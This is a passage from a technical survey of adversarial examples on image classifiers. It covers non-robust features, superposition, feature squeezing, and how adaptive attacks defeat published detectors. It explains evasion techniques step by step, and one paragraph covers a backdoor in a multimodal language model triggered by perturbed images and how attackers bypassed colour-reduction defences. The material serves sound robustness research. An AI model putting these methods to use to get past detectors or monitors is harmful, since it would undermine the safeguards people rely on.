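With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these perturbations fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time, almost as often as standard projected gradient descent (99.6%). But they produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations. The table gives the results alongside those of Ilyas and colleagues.

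| Perturbations used for training | Correct label on ordinary images | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 of 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L2 of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard attack, L∞ of 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, L2 of 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, L∞ of 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring examples learned to call birds cats, as a person would have. With the standard attack under the L∞ budget, the new network also followed the visible object more often than the perturbation, so the strength of the signal depends on the attack as well as on the data.

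Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then altered its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the vulnerability in this task came entirely from overfitting.

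Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing faults such as overfitting will therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the case for a link between signal and transfer, because new networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. Both points are sound. The standard attacks of the time exploit real signal to a considerable degree, but an attacker who knows the classifier does not need that signal.

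### Superposition

The 2019 experiment does not show how a network represents non-robust features or why small changes to an image can affect them so much. One proposed answer is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer typically represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 512 units has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates or suppresses others. This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any given image and the network can learn to ignore faint activations.

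An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the target, but raising all 100 by the same amount adds 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, but with features inside the network instead of pixels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work with networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per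 dimension.

The evidence for real image classifiers is indirect because nobody knows how to adjust their superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders described the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a normal image activated 126 dictionary features on average, while an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. To explain the 2019 result, Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations combine pieces of useful features, so a new network can learn from them.

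Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained simple networks to decide which of several groups of numbers had the largest total. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the attacks closely followed the direction that the overlaps between features predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

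They then narrowed the layer before the output in vision transformers, a type of image classifier. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional network labelled 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the strongest result comes from a network few people would use. Overlaps in earlier layers might matter more, but this test did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

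In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi tried to connect superposition with non-robust features by giving small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas a normally trained network kept all 100 features at two of them. This fits both accounts, but the design made the result likely. The attacker's budget was 10% of the length of an average input, or roughly 1, and no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, still lists adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that superposition "was proposed to explain".

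### Small effects on human choices

If perturbations contain real evidence about the target class, people might also respond to it slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were visible, changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. The control pictures had the same perturbations added upside down, which barely affected the networks. Most people made more mistakes with the upright perturbations: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

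*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Some of the increase may have come from perturbations that hid important details. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control.

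Their later experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of the same picture for as long as people liked. In one, 389 participants saw pairs such as two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. Averaged over perturbations of 2 to 16 steps, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With only 2 steps they chose it 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Asking about trucks instead changed people's answers to the same pair, so they were not simply picking the less distorted picture.

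*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reached a more sceptical conclusion. It tested whether people agree with the labels that networks give to adversarial images, and found that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Both findings can be right, because agreeing on a label is a harder test than comparing two versions of one picture. People seem to detect a little of the signal, but far too little to change what they think an ordinary picture shows.

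### What the explanations predict about filters

If perturbations work through non-robust features, removing those features should reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues came close to testing this when they built a CIFAR-10 training set meant to contain only robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the original. A network trained normally on this set had a clean accuracy of 85.4%, about 10 points lower than one trained normally on the original images. Its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for the network trained on the original images.

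Most of the 10-point drop in clean accuracy probably came from the procedure used to build the training set. When Ilyas and colleagues built a set the same way from an ordinary network's features, clean accuracy was 87.7% and robust accuracy was 0.8%. Removing the non-robust features therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the drop. Adversarial training on the original images lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and gave much better robust accuracy, 82.5%. The loss is not inevitable in every task, because Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A filter placed in front of an existing classifier may reduce accuracy more than these figures suggest, since that classifier has learned to rely on the features the filter removes.

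Perturbations of Nakkiran's kind, by contrast, contain little that a classifier needs, so a filter could in principle remove them without reducing clean accuracy. A defender could also catch many of them by comparing the classifier's answer with that of a separately trained network. But an attacker who knew about the second network could target both networks, and the standard method already produces perturbations that often transfer to other networks.

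Superposition suggests that a pixel filter will have trouble isolating the perturbation, because it consists of many small changes to features that the network also uses for normal images. A detector that examines activity inside the network might do better, since attacked images in Gorton and Lewis's experiment activated nearly three times as many features as normal ones. But their attacks were not designed to limit that number, and an adaptive attacker could search for perturbations that also minimise it.

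## Feature squeezing, a detector built on blurring and coarser colours

A defender can check a label by running the same network again on a simplified copy of the image, which is easier than running a second network on the original. If the label depended on fine detail that the copy lacks, the two outputs should differ. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this idea to build a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no training beyond choosing a threshold. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than anyone needs to recognise an object, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. A "squeezer" is a simple filter that removes some of it.

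### Rounding colours and taking medians

One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels from the usual 256, or eight bits. To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to b bits, the filter computes:

$$x' = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

Three bits give eight levels, spaced 1/7 or about 0.143 apart. A value of 0.40 multiplied by 7 is 2.8, which rounds to 3, and dividing by 7 gives 0.429. If an attacker raises the value to 0.43, the result is still 0.429, so the change disappears.

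Rounding can also enlarge a change. A value of 0.35 rounds down to 0.286, but 0.381 rounds up to 0.429, so adding 0.031 shifts the filtered value by 0.143. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, changes of up to 8/255 would let an attacker move about 44% of them to a different level. An attacker who knows about the rounding can deliberately push values across the boundaries between levels, which a perturbation computed without regard to the rounding does only by accident.

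The other main squeezer is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. In the 2×2 version that Xu and colleagues used, the window contains the pixel itself and its neighbours above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left. Four numbers have two middle values, and the filter takes the larger. Here is a patch of dark grey with one white dot, followed by the filtered values of its four lower-right pixels:

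$$\begin{pmatrix}0.20&0.22&0.21\\0.23&1.00&0.22\\0.21&0.20&0.24\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.23&0.22\\0.23&0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

The dot's window contains 0.20, 0.22, 0.23 and 1.00, so the dot becomes 0.23. The filter can never output a single extreme value from such a window. But if an attacker adds 0.03 to every pixel in the patch, every filtered value also rises by 0.03.

The squeezers therefore suit different attacks. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, which L∞ and L2 attacks produce, and the median filter removes large changes to a few pixels, which L0 attacks produce. The results on MNIST fit this well. Reducing the digits to pure black and white raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack, because a change of 0.3 cannot push a nearly black or nearly white pixel past the cutoff of 0.5. Accuracy on images from the L0 version stayed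 at 0%. A 3×3 median filter raised it to between 59% and 67%, depending on the target class.

The division was less clear on CIFAR-10. The 2×2 median filter restored the correct label for 83% to 88% of images from each Carlini–Wagner attack, and 4-bit colour did better on only one of them, an L2 attack. The median filter reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%, while 4-bit colour reduced it to 93.1%.

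### Comparing the answers

Xu and colleagues advised against using a squeezer alone. Against the black-and-white filter, for example, an attacker could submit an image made of values of 0.49 and 0.51. It would look plain grey to a person, but the filter could turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker liked. They instead compared the classifier's softmax output for the original image, g(x), with its output for the squeezed copy:

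$$\text{score} = \sum_i \big|\,g(x)_i - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})_i\,\big|$$

The score runs from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class for the original and a different class for the copy. Suppose the output for three classes is (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for the original and (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) for the copy. The differences are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.01, which add up to a score of 1.80. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds the threshold. An accepted image keeps its original label, so squeezing affects the results on normal images only when it causes a false alarm.

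Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that at most 5% of a sample of normal images exceeded it. They tested the detector against up to eleven static attacks per collection of images, using 100 adversarial images from each attack. For colour images they added a third squeezer, non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area. The table gives the results for the best combinations.

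| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of images from every Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 55% of those from repeated gradient-sign steps and 21% of those from the single-step method. Xu and colleagues were surprised that the oldest and simplest attacks evaded detection most often, and suspected that the larger perturbations these attacks make were the reason.

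The false positive rates are also high for most uses. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a rate of 4.9% means about 490 false alarms per attack. When Xu and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 threshold to cut the false positive rate to 1.28%, the detection rate fell to 62%. The false positive rate also depends on the classifier. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), used the median filter alone with a weaker CIFAR-10 network that was right only 78% of the time. That detector rejected 20% of normal images, probably because the network's predictions were unstable to begin with.

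That note explicitly left out attackers who adapt to the filter. In the main paper, Xu and colleagues said they could not guarantee that an adaptive attacker would fail, but they expected the detector to make attacks considerably harder.

### Attacks designed for the filters

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with attackers who knew everything about the defence. They used a Carlini–Wagner-style search for the smallest L2 change and adapted it to each squeezer in turn, then to the detector. From each dataset, they sampled 100 images at random and kept those the classifier got right.

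Rounding hinders such a search because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. He and colleagues therefore computed gradients on the classifier without the filter. After each step, they checked whether the rounded version of the current image fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest change that worked. The median filter did not need this workaround, so they included it in the network under attack.

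To attack the detector, they combined gradients from the original and the median-filtered image, and used the rounded copy only when computing the score. They accepted an image only if the classifier mislabelled it and its score was below 0.3076, a threshold from an early version of the detector. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. The table's figures are average L2 distortions.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
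|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector with colour reduction and a 2×2 median filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection. A larger 5×5 filter on MNIST even lowered the distortion to 0.61, perhaps because it blurred away much of the digit and left less evidence for the attacker to overcome. Colour reduction raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 more than fourfold, to 0.945. But spread evenly over the image, that is only about four steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale, and little more than half the length of a full 8/255 perturbation.

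Even 0.945 probably overstates the protection that rounding gives. The attack on the whole CIFAR-10 detector needed a distortion of only 0.601, although its images had to get past the median filter as well as the same 3-bit rounding. An image that scores low enough to pass the detector will nearly always keep its wrong label after rounding, so the search against rounding alone must have missed smaller changes that would have worked. The 0.945 is therefore only an upper bound on the distortion an attacker needs.

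The detector's scores were even less useful on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial images averaged 0.168 and the original images averaged 0.225. Lowering the threshold enough to catch most of the adversarial images would therefore have rejected many normal ones. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) used a similar attack, which penalised disagreement between the predictions on an image before and after squeezing, and it also greatly reduced the detection rate.

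### The dispute over MNIST

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper. On MNIST they now used a more accurate classifier and a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the one He and colleagues had attacked. The adaptive attack's success rate against this detector fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks, and was 44% or 24% for targeted attacks, depending on the target.

Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit. The successful untargeted images had an average L∞ change of 0.79, and many looked obviously tampered with. When they clipped the changes to the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the attack's success rate fell to 1% for untargeted attacks and 0% for targeted ones.

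The objection about size is fair, because the MNIST distortion of 4.76 that He and colleagues called very small has the same L2 length as turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. The clipped results are weaker evidence, because the attack was designed to minimise L2 length and its output was then clipped to an L∞ limit, whereas projected gradient descent searches for the best image within that limit.

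MNIST is also the easiest case for this defence, since its images are already almost black and white. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on colour images because they lacked a compatible version of non-local means. Their CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 is far looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had beaten, and their 5-bit rounding is gentler than 3-bit rounding. Non-local means might have made up some of the difference, but neither group tested that.

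Xu and colleagues also proposed adding randomness to hinder attackers. When they chose the black-and-white cutoff at random from values around 0.5, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who designed changes to work against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once raised the rate to 47%, but those changes were larger and more visible.

### Why adding weak defences together helped little

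Combining detectors could in theory catch more attacks. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of attacks will get past all three. He and colleagues tested this with three detectors from other research groups that were not designed to work together. Two were networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, one from the image and the other from the classifier's internal activity. The third measured how unusual the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer was. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three did.

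On CIFAR-10, the average distortion needed to fool the unprotected network was 0.11. With all three detectors in place it was 0.18, which is 60% more but still invisible. To see why the gain was so small, He and colleagues made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tried them on the other two:

| Examples made to evade | Also evaded the image detector | Also evaded the activity detector | Also evaded the last-layer detector |
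|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activity detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The detectors' misses were far from independent. The last-layer detector added almost nothing, because examples made to evade either of the others nearly always evaded it too. Such transfer explains only part of the result, since more than half of the examples made to evade the image detector failed against the activity detector. The rest is explained by the attacker being able to search for one image that meets every condition at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, and each extra detector adds only one condition. Adding detectors would help much more if evading one made another harder to evade, but this effect was too weak among these three.

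He et al. found the same pattern in a defence made of many classifiers, most of which specialised in telling certain digits apart. The attack fooled all the relevant classifiers at once on every MNIST image, with 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

### Attackers who do not know about the filter

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that the original detection rates depend on the attacker looking for very small changes, even when the attacker is unaware of the filter. They ran ordinary attacks at higher strength against the published MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, with the same classifiers and thresholds and without adapting the attacks to the squeezers.

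Xu and colleagues had set κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, to 10 in their Carlini–Wagner attacks. At that value, Sharma and Chen's untargeted attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time, and their targeted attacks never did. With κ at 50, between 94% and 98% of attacks succeeded, and the untargeted ones had an average L2 distortion of 1.42. Repeated gradient-sign steps succeeded every time with an average L∞ change of 0.07, about twice the usual limit. On MNIST, the strongest Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded between 87% and 100% of the time, but they made large changes to the images.

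An adversarial example that only just crosses the boundary between two classes tends to return to its original class when a filter disturbs it, so the classifier gives different labels before and after squeezing. If the example lies well inside the wrong class, the label stays the same and is still wrong. In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues attributed part of their success to the fact that Carlini–Wagner attacks change the image as little as possible.

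In recent comparisons, feature squeezing's performance depended heavily on the attack. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255. It detected 100% of images from projected gradient descent, but only 14% from a Carlini–Wagner attack and 5% from the single-step method. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, measured how accurately it told normal images from adversarial ones. Accuracy was 86% for a Carlini–Wagner attack, 74% for projected gradient descent, 61% for the single-step method and 50%, no better than chance, for an attack based on image frequencies.

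Both teams tested feature squeezing against their own detectors, and neither adapted an attack to it. A proper re-test would attack the squeezing score directly, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did with the scores of four other detectors in *Learning to Verify* (2026).

The nearest recent equivalent for colour reduction comes from *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The attackers planted a hidden fault in a model that handles both images and text, and used perturbed images to trigger it. Reducing the images to 5-bit colour lowered the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 82%, and 4-bit colour lowered it to 0%. When the attackers accounted for the rounding by using an approximate gradient for it, the success rate against 4-bit colour rose to 99%.

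## Ten detectors tested in 2017

Feature squeezing was one of many detectors that researchers proposed in 2016 and 2017. Carlini and Wagner tested ten others, from seven papers, in the same study that defined the three levels of attacker knowledge. Seven of the ten had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

They first ran the L2 version of their own attack as a static attack. They then designed an adaptive attack for every detector except two, which had already failed the static test. Distortions in this section are average L2 lengths.

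### Training a second network to spot attacks

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training images, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. If so, a network could learn to recognise them. They made adversarial versions of the training images, assigned them all to an extra class, "adversarial", and trained a new classifier on the original and altered images together. On MNIST, it recognised more than 99% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method and wrongly rejected only 0.5% of normal images. But a classifier trained only on that method recognised fewer than 10% of images from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. This suggests that it had learned features specific to one attack rather than a general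 property of adversarial examples.

Gong, Wang and Ku had a similar idea, but left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label images as normal or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on images from their own attack. On MNIST, the first detector then caught 98.5% of static attacks, and Gong, Wang and Ku's caught 98%.

The first detector's extra class is another output of the classifier, so an attacker can run the usual search on the retrained network and aim for an ordinary wrong label. This adaptive attack succeeded on every image, and the distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

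With a separate detector, the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner joined them into a single function G with one more class than the classifier. For the ordinary classes, G keeps the classifier's logits, Z(x). If D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive for images it considers adversarial, the extra class gets this logit:

$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big) \times \max_j Z(x)_j$$

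Suppose the classifier's logits for three classes are 8, 3 and 1. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so G classifies the image as adversarial. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra logit is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so G assigns the image to the first class. As long as the classifier's largest logit is positive, any image that G assigns to an ordinary class gets the same label from the classifier and passes the detector. The attacker can therefore treat G as one network and search for an image that it assigns to the target class.

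Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so a single value of c, the weight their attack gives to success, can work throughout the search. The attack on G succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, where both detectors had already done badly against static attacks, adaptive attacks increased the distortion by less than 5%.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that examines the activity of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of weak attacks on CIFAR-10, such as the fast gradient sign method. They then tested Carlini and Wagner's own attack without adapting it to the detector. The best detector they could train caught 81% of these attacks and wrongly rejected 28% of normal images. The detector failed completely when they attacked G, the function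 that combines the classifier and detector.

Metzen and colleagues had already found this weakness. They designed an attack that increases a weighted sum of two errors:

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x, 1)$$

The first term is the classifier's error on the correct label y, and the second is the detector's error on the label "adversarial". With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. After the detector was trained against this attack with σ varying at random, its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ tested.

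Carlini and Wagner describe only the ordinary training method, so their result does not show how well the hardened detector would do. Still, 70% is not high when guessing gives 50%, and the attack could change each colour value by at most one step out of 255.

### Principal components and MNIST's blank borders

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of images by the directions in which they vary. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it has 784 coefficients, one for each component. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, observed that adversarial images had unusually large coefficients on the last components, which contribute little to normal images. They divided each coefficient by its standard deviation across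 the training images, then used the variance of the last few results as a suspicion score.

On MNIST, this score separated normal and adversarial images perfectly. Every image altered by the fast gradient sign method scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for normal images. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried an adaptive attack that had to keep the score within the normal range. It produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

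Carlini and Wagner traced the enormous numbers to the pixels around the edge of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly 0. The last 74 components consist mainly of those pixels, so they account for less than 10^−30 of the variance in the training images. If a component has a standard deviation of 10^−14, a change of 0.01 along it amounts to a trillion standard deviations. Ordinary attacks change the border slightly because they aren't designed to avoid it, but an attacker who knows about the detector can leave it blank.

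CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the normal and adversarial ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported a 92.8% chance that a random adversarial CIFAR-10 image would score higher than a random normal one. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner's attack searches much more thoroughly for the smallest possible change.

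If adversarial examples depend on the last components, a classifier that doesn't receive those components should be harder to fool. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) trained MNIST classifiers on the first few dozen components and tested them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, aimed at the whole system. At an L2 distance of 1.0, keeping 40 components reduced the attack's success rate from about 65% to 29.5%.

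Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The most robust kept 25 and took nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the one that kept all 784. But these were simple networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged. An ordinary convolutional network, which uses that arrangement, was more accurate and harder to fool even without a defence. Projecting images onto the first components and back before giving them to a convolutional network did not make it more robust. Bhagoji and colleagues had seen only a marginal gain with such a network. The attacks on classifiers that keep only the first components also defeat Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, because they leave the last components unchanged.

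In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) first built a detector from the last PCA components of one hidden layer. It was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet photographs, but they dropped it after realising that those components barely affect the label, so an attacker could remove the evidence without weakening the attack. Their final detector chained simple classifiers, one for each convolutional layer, and was about 91% accurate on one network and 83% on another.

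The first classifier in the chain caught 62% of static Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST, with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner put the whole chain's false positive rates at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Those two figures are doubtful because they were calculated as if the chain rejects an image when any of its classifiers does, whereas Li and Li designed it to accept an image as soon as one classifier is sure that it is normal. The first classifier's results do not depend on this rule and are poor enough to count against the detector, at least on these two datasets.

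### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also proposed testing a whole batch of images at once. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, looks for a function f whose average differs as much as possible between two sets of images:

$$\text{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{f} \Big( \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} f(a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(b) \Big)$$

Here A and B are the two sets of images, |A| and |B| are their sizes, and f can be any member of a fixed family of smooth functions. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the test repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the measure. With enough images, it will in theory detect any difference between two distributions. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 images altered by the fast gradient sign method, or 100 altered by JSMA, to detect a difference. The test cannot identify which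 images in a batch are adversarial, and an attacker can weaken it by mixing in normal ones.

Carlini and Wagner's static attack passed the test with 100 MNIST images and with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Grosse and colleagues later added a note to their paper acknowledging that attacks of this kind defeat their approach. They may well be right that the distributions must differ, but their argument can't be used to work out how large the difference is or how many images a test would need. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) compared normal and altered images by the statistics of a network's inner layers. Adversarial perturbations shifted these statistics about as much as random noise of the same size, although they reduced accuracy far more.

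Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, instead scored single images. They assumed that normal images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial perturbations push images off it. They measured this in the last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to be close together. If φ(x) is that layer's output and X_t is the set of training images in the predicted class t, the density score, averaged over those images, is:

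$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is high when the image is close to many training images of the class the network assigns to it. The detector rejects images with low scores.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial example. In 80% of cases the detector gave the adversarial example a higher score, meaning it rated it as more natural than the original. Feinman and colleagues, however, had found that about 92% of adversarial images scored lower than their originals. They had used the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which made changes with an average L2 length of 2.70, more than ten times what the L2 version needs on CIFAR-10.

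A normal image may be unusual for its class, while a targeted attack can move an image towards features typical of the target class. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) likewise found that normal and adversarial images with the same label overlap in a classifier's feature space.

The density score worked better on MNIST, where it caught the static attack. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner took an image that already fooled the classifier and continued the search with an extra penalty:

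$$\max\big(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

Carlini and Wagner set ε, which here is a threshold and not a perturbation budget, to the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the adversarial image scores higher than half of them. The attack succeeded, but the distortion rose to 3.81, which people can begin to notice. They compare the detector to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type of system already known to resist attacks fairly well on MNIST.

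### Blurring and dropout

Li and Li's second proposal was to replace each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. On ImageNet photographs they already knew to be adversarial, this put the correct label among the network's top five guesses 73% of the time, up from almost never. It also removed 80% of Carlini and Wagner's static attacks when the images were only just misclassified. But a convolutional layer can do the same averaging, so an attacker can treat the blur as an extra first layer and compute gradients through it. This adaptive attack needed no more distortion than one on the unprotected network.

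Feinman and colleagues' second detector used dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but they left it on, ran each image through the network many times and measured how much the answers varied. They expected this to catch adversarial images that lie near a boundary between classes but too close to normal images for the density score to detect.

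If F_r(x) is the list of softmax scores from run r, the uncertainty over L runs is:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

U equals the variance of each class's score across the runs, added up over all classes. If every run gives the same scores, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", U is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, a threshold of 0.02. If 29 runs are certain of one class and the other run is certain of a different class, U is about 0.064, so the detector rejects the image.

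With that threshold, the detector caught 96% of weak attacks on MNIST and rejected fewer than 1% of normal images. It caught 75% of static Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Most of the other detectors did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner first tried the method that had worked against the separate detector networks. They built a joint function with an extra class, using U(x) minus the threshold in place of the detector's output. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

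The attack failed because U depends on softmax scores rather than logits. Where every run assigns nearly all the probability to the same class, these scores barely change and U is almost flat, but near a decision boundary they change sharply. No single value of c worked throughout the search, so gradient descent rarely found a successful adversarial image. The same problem had made earlier attacks look weak against defensive distillation. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the detector would have seemed to resist an attacker with full knowledge.

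Their second attack left U out altogether. They drew K random dropout patterns, which gave them K fixed networks with logits Z_1 to Z_K, and added up the usual attack loss over all of them:

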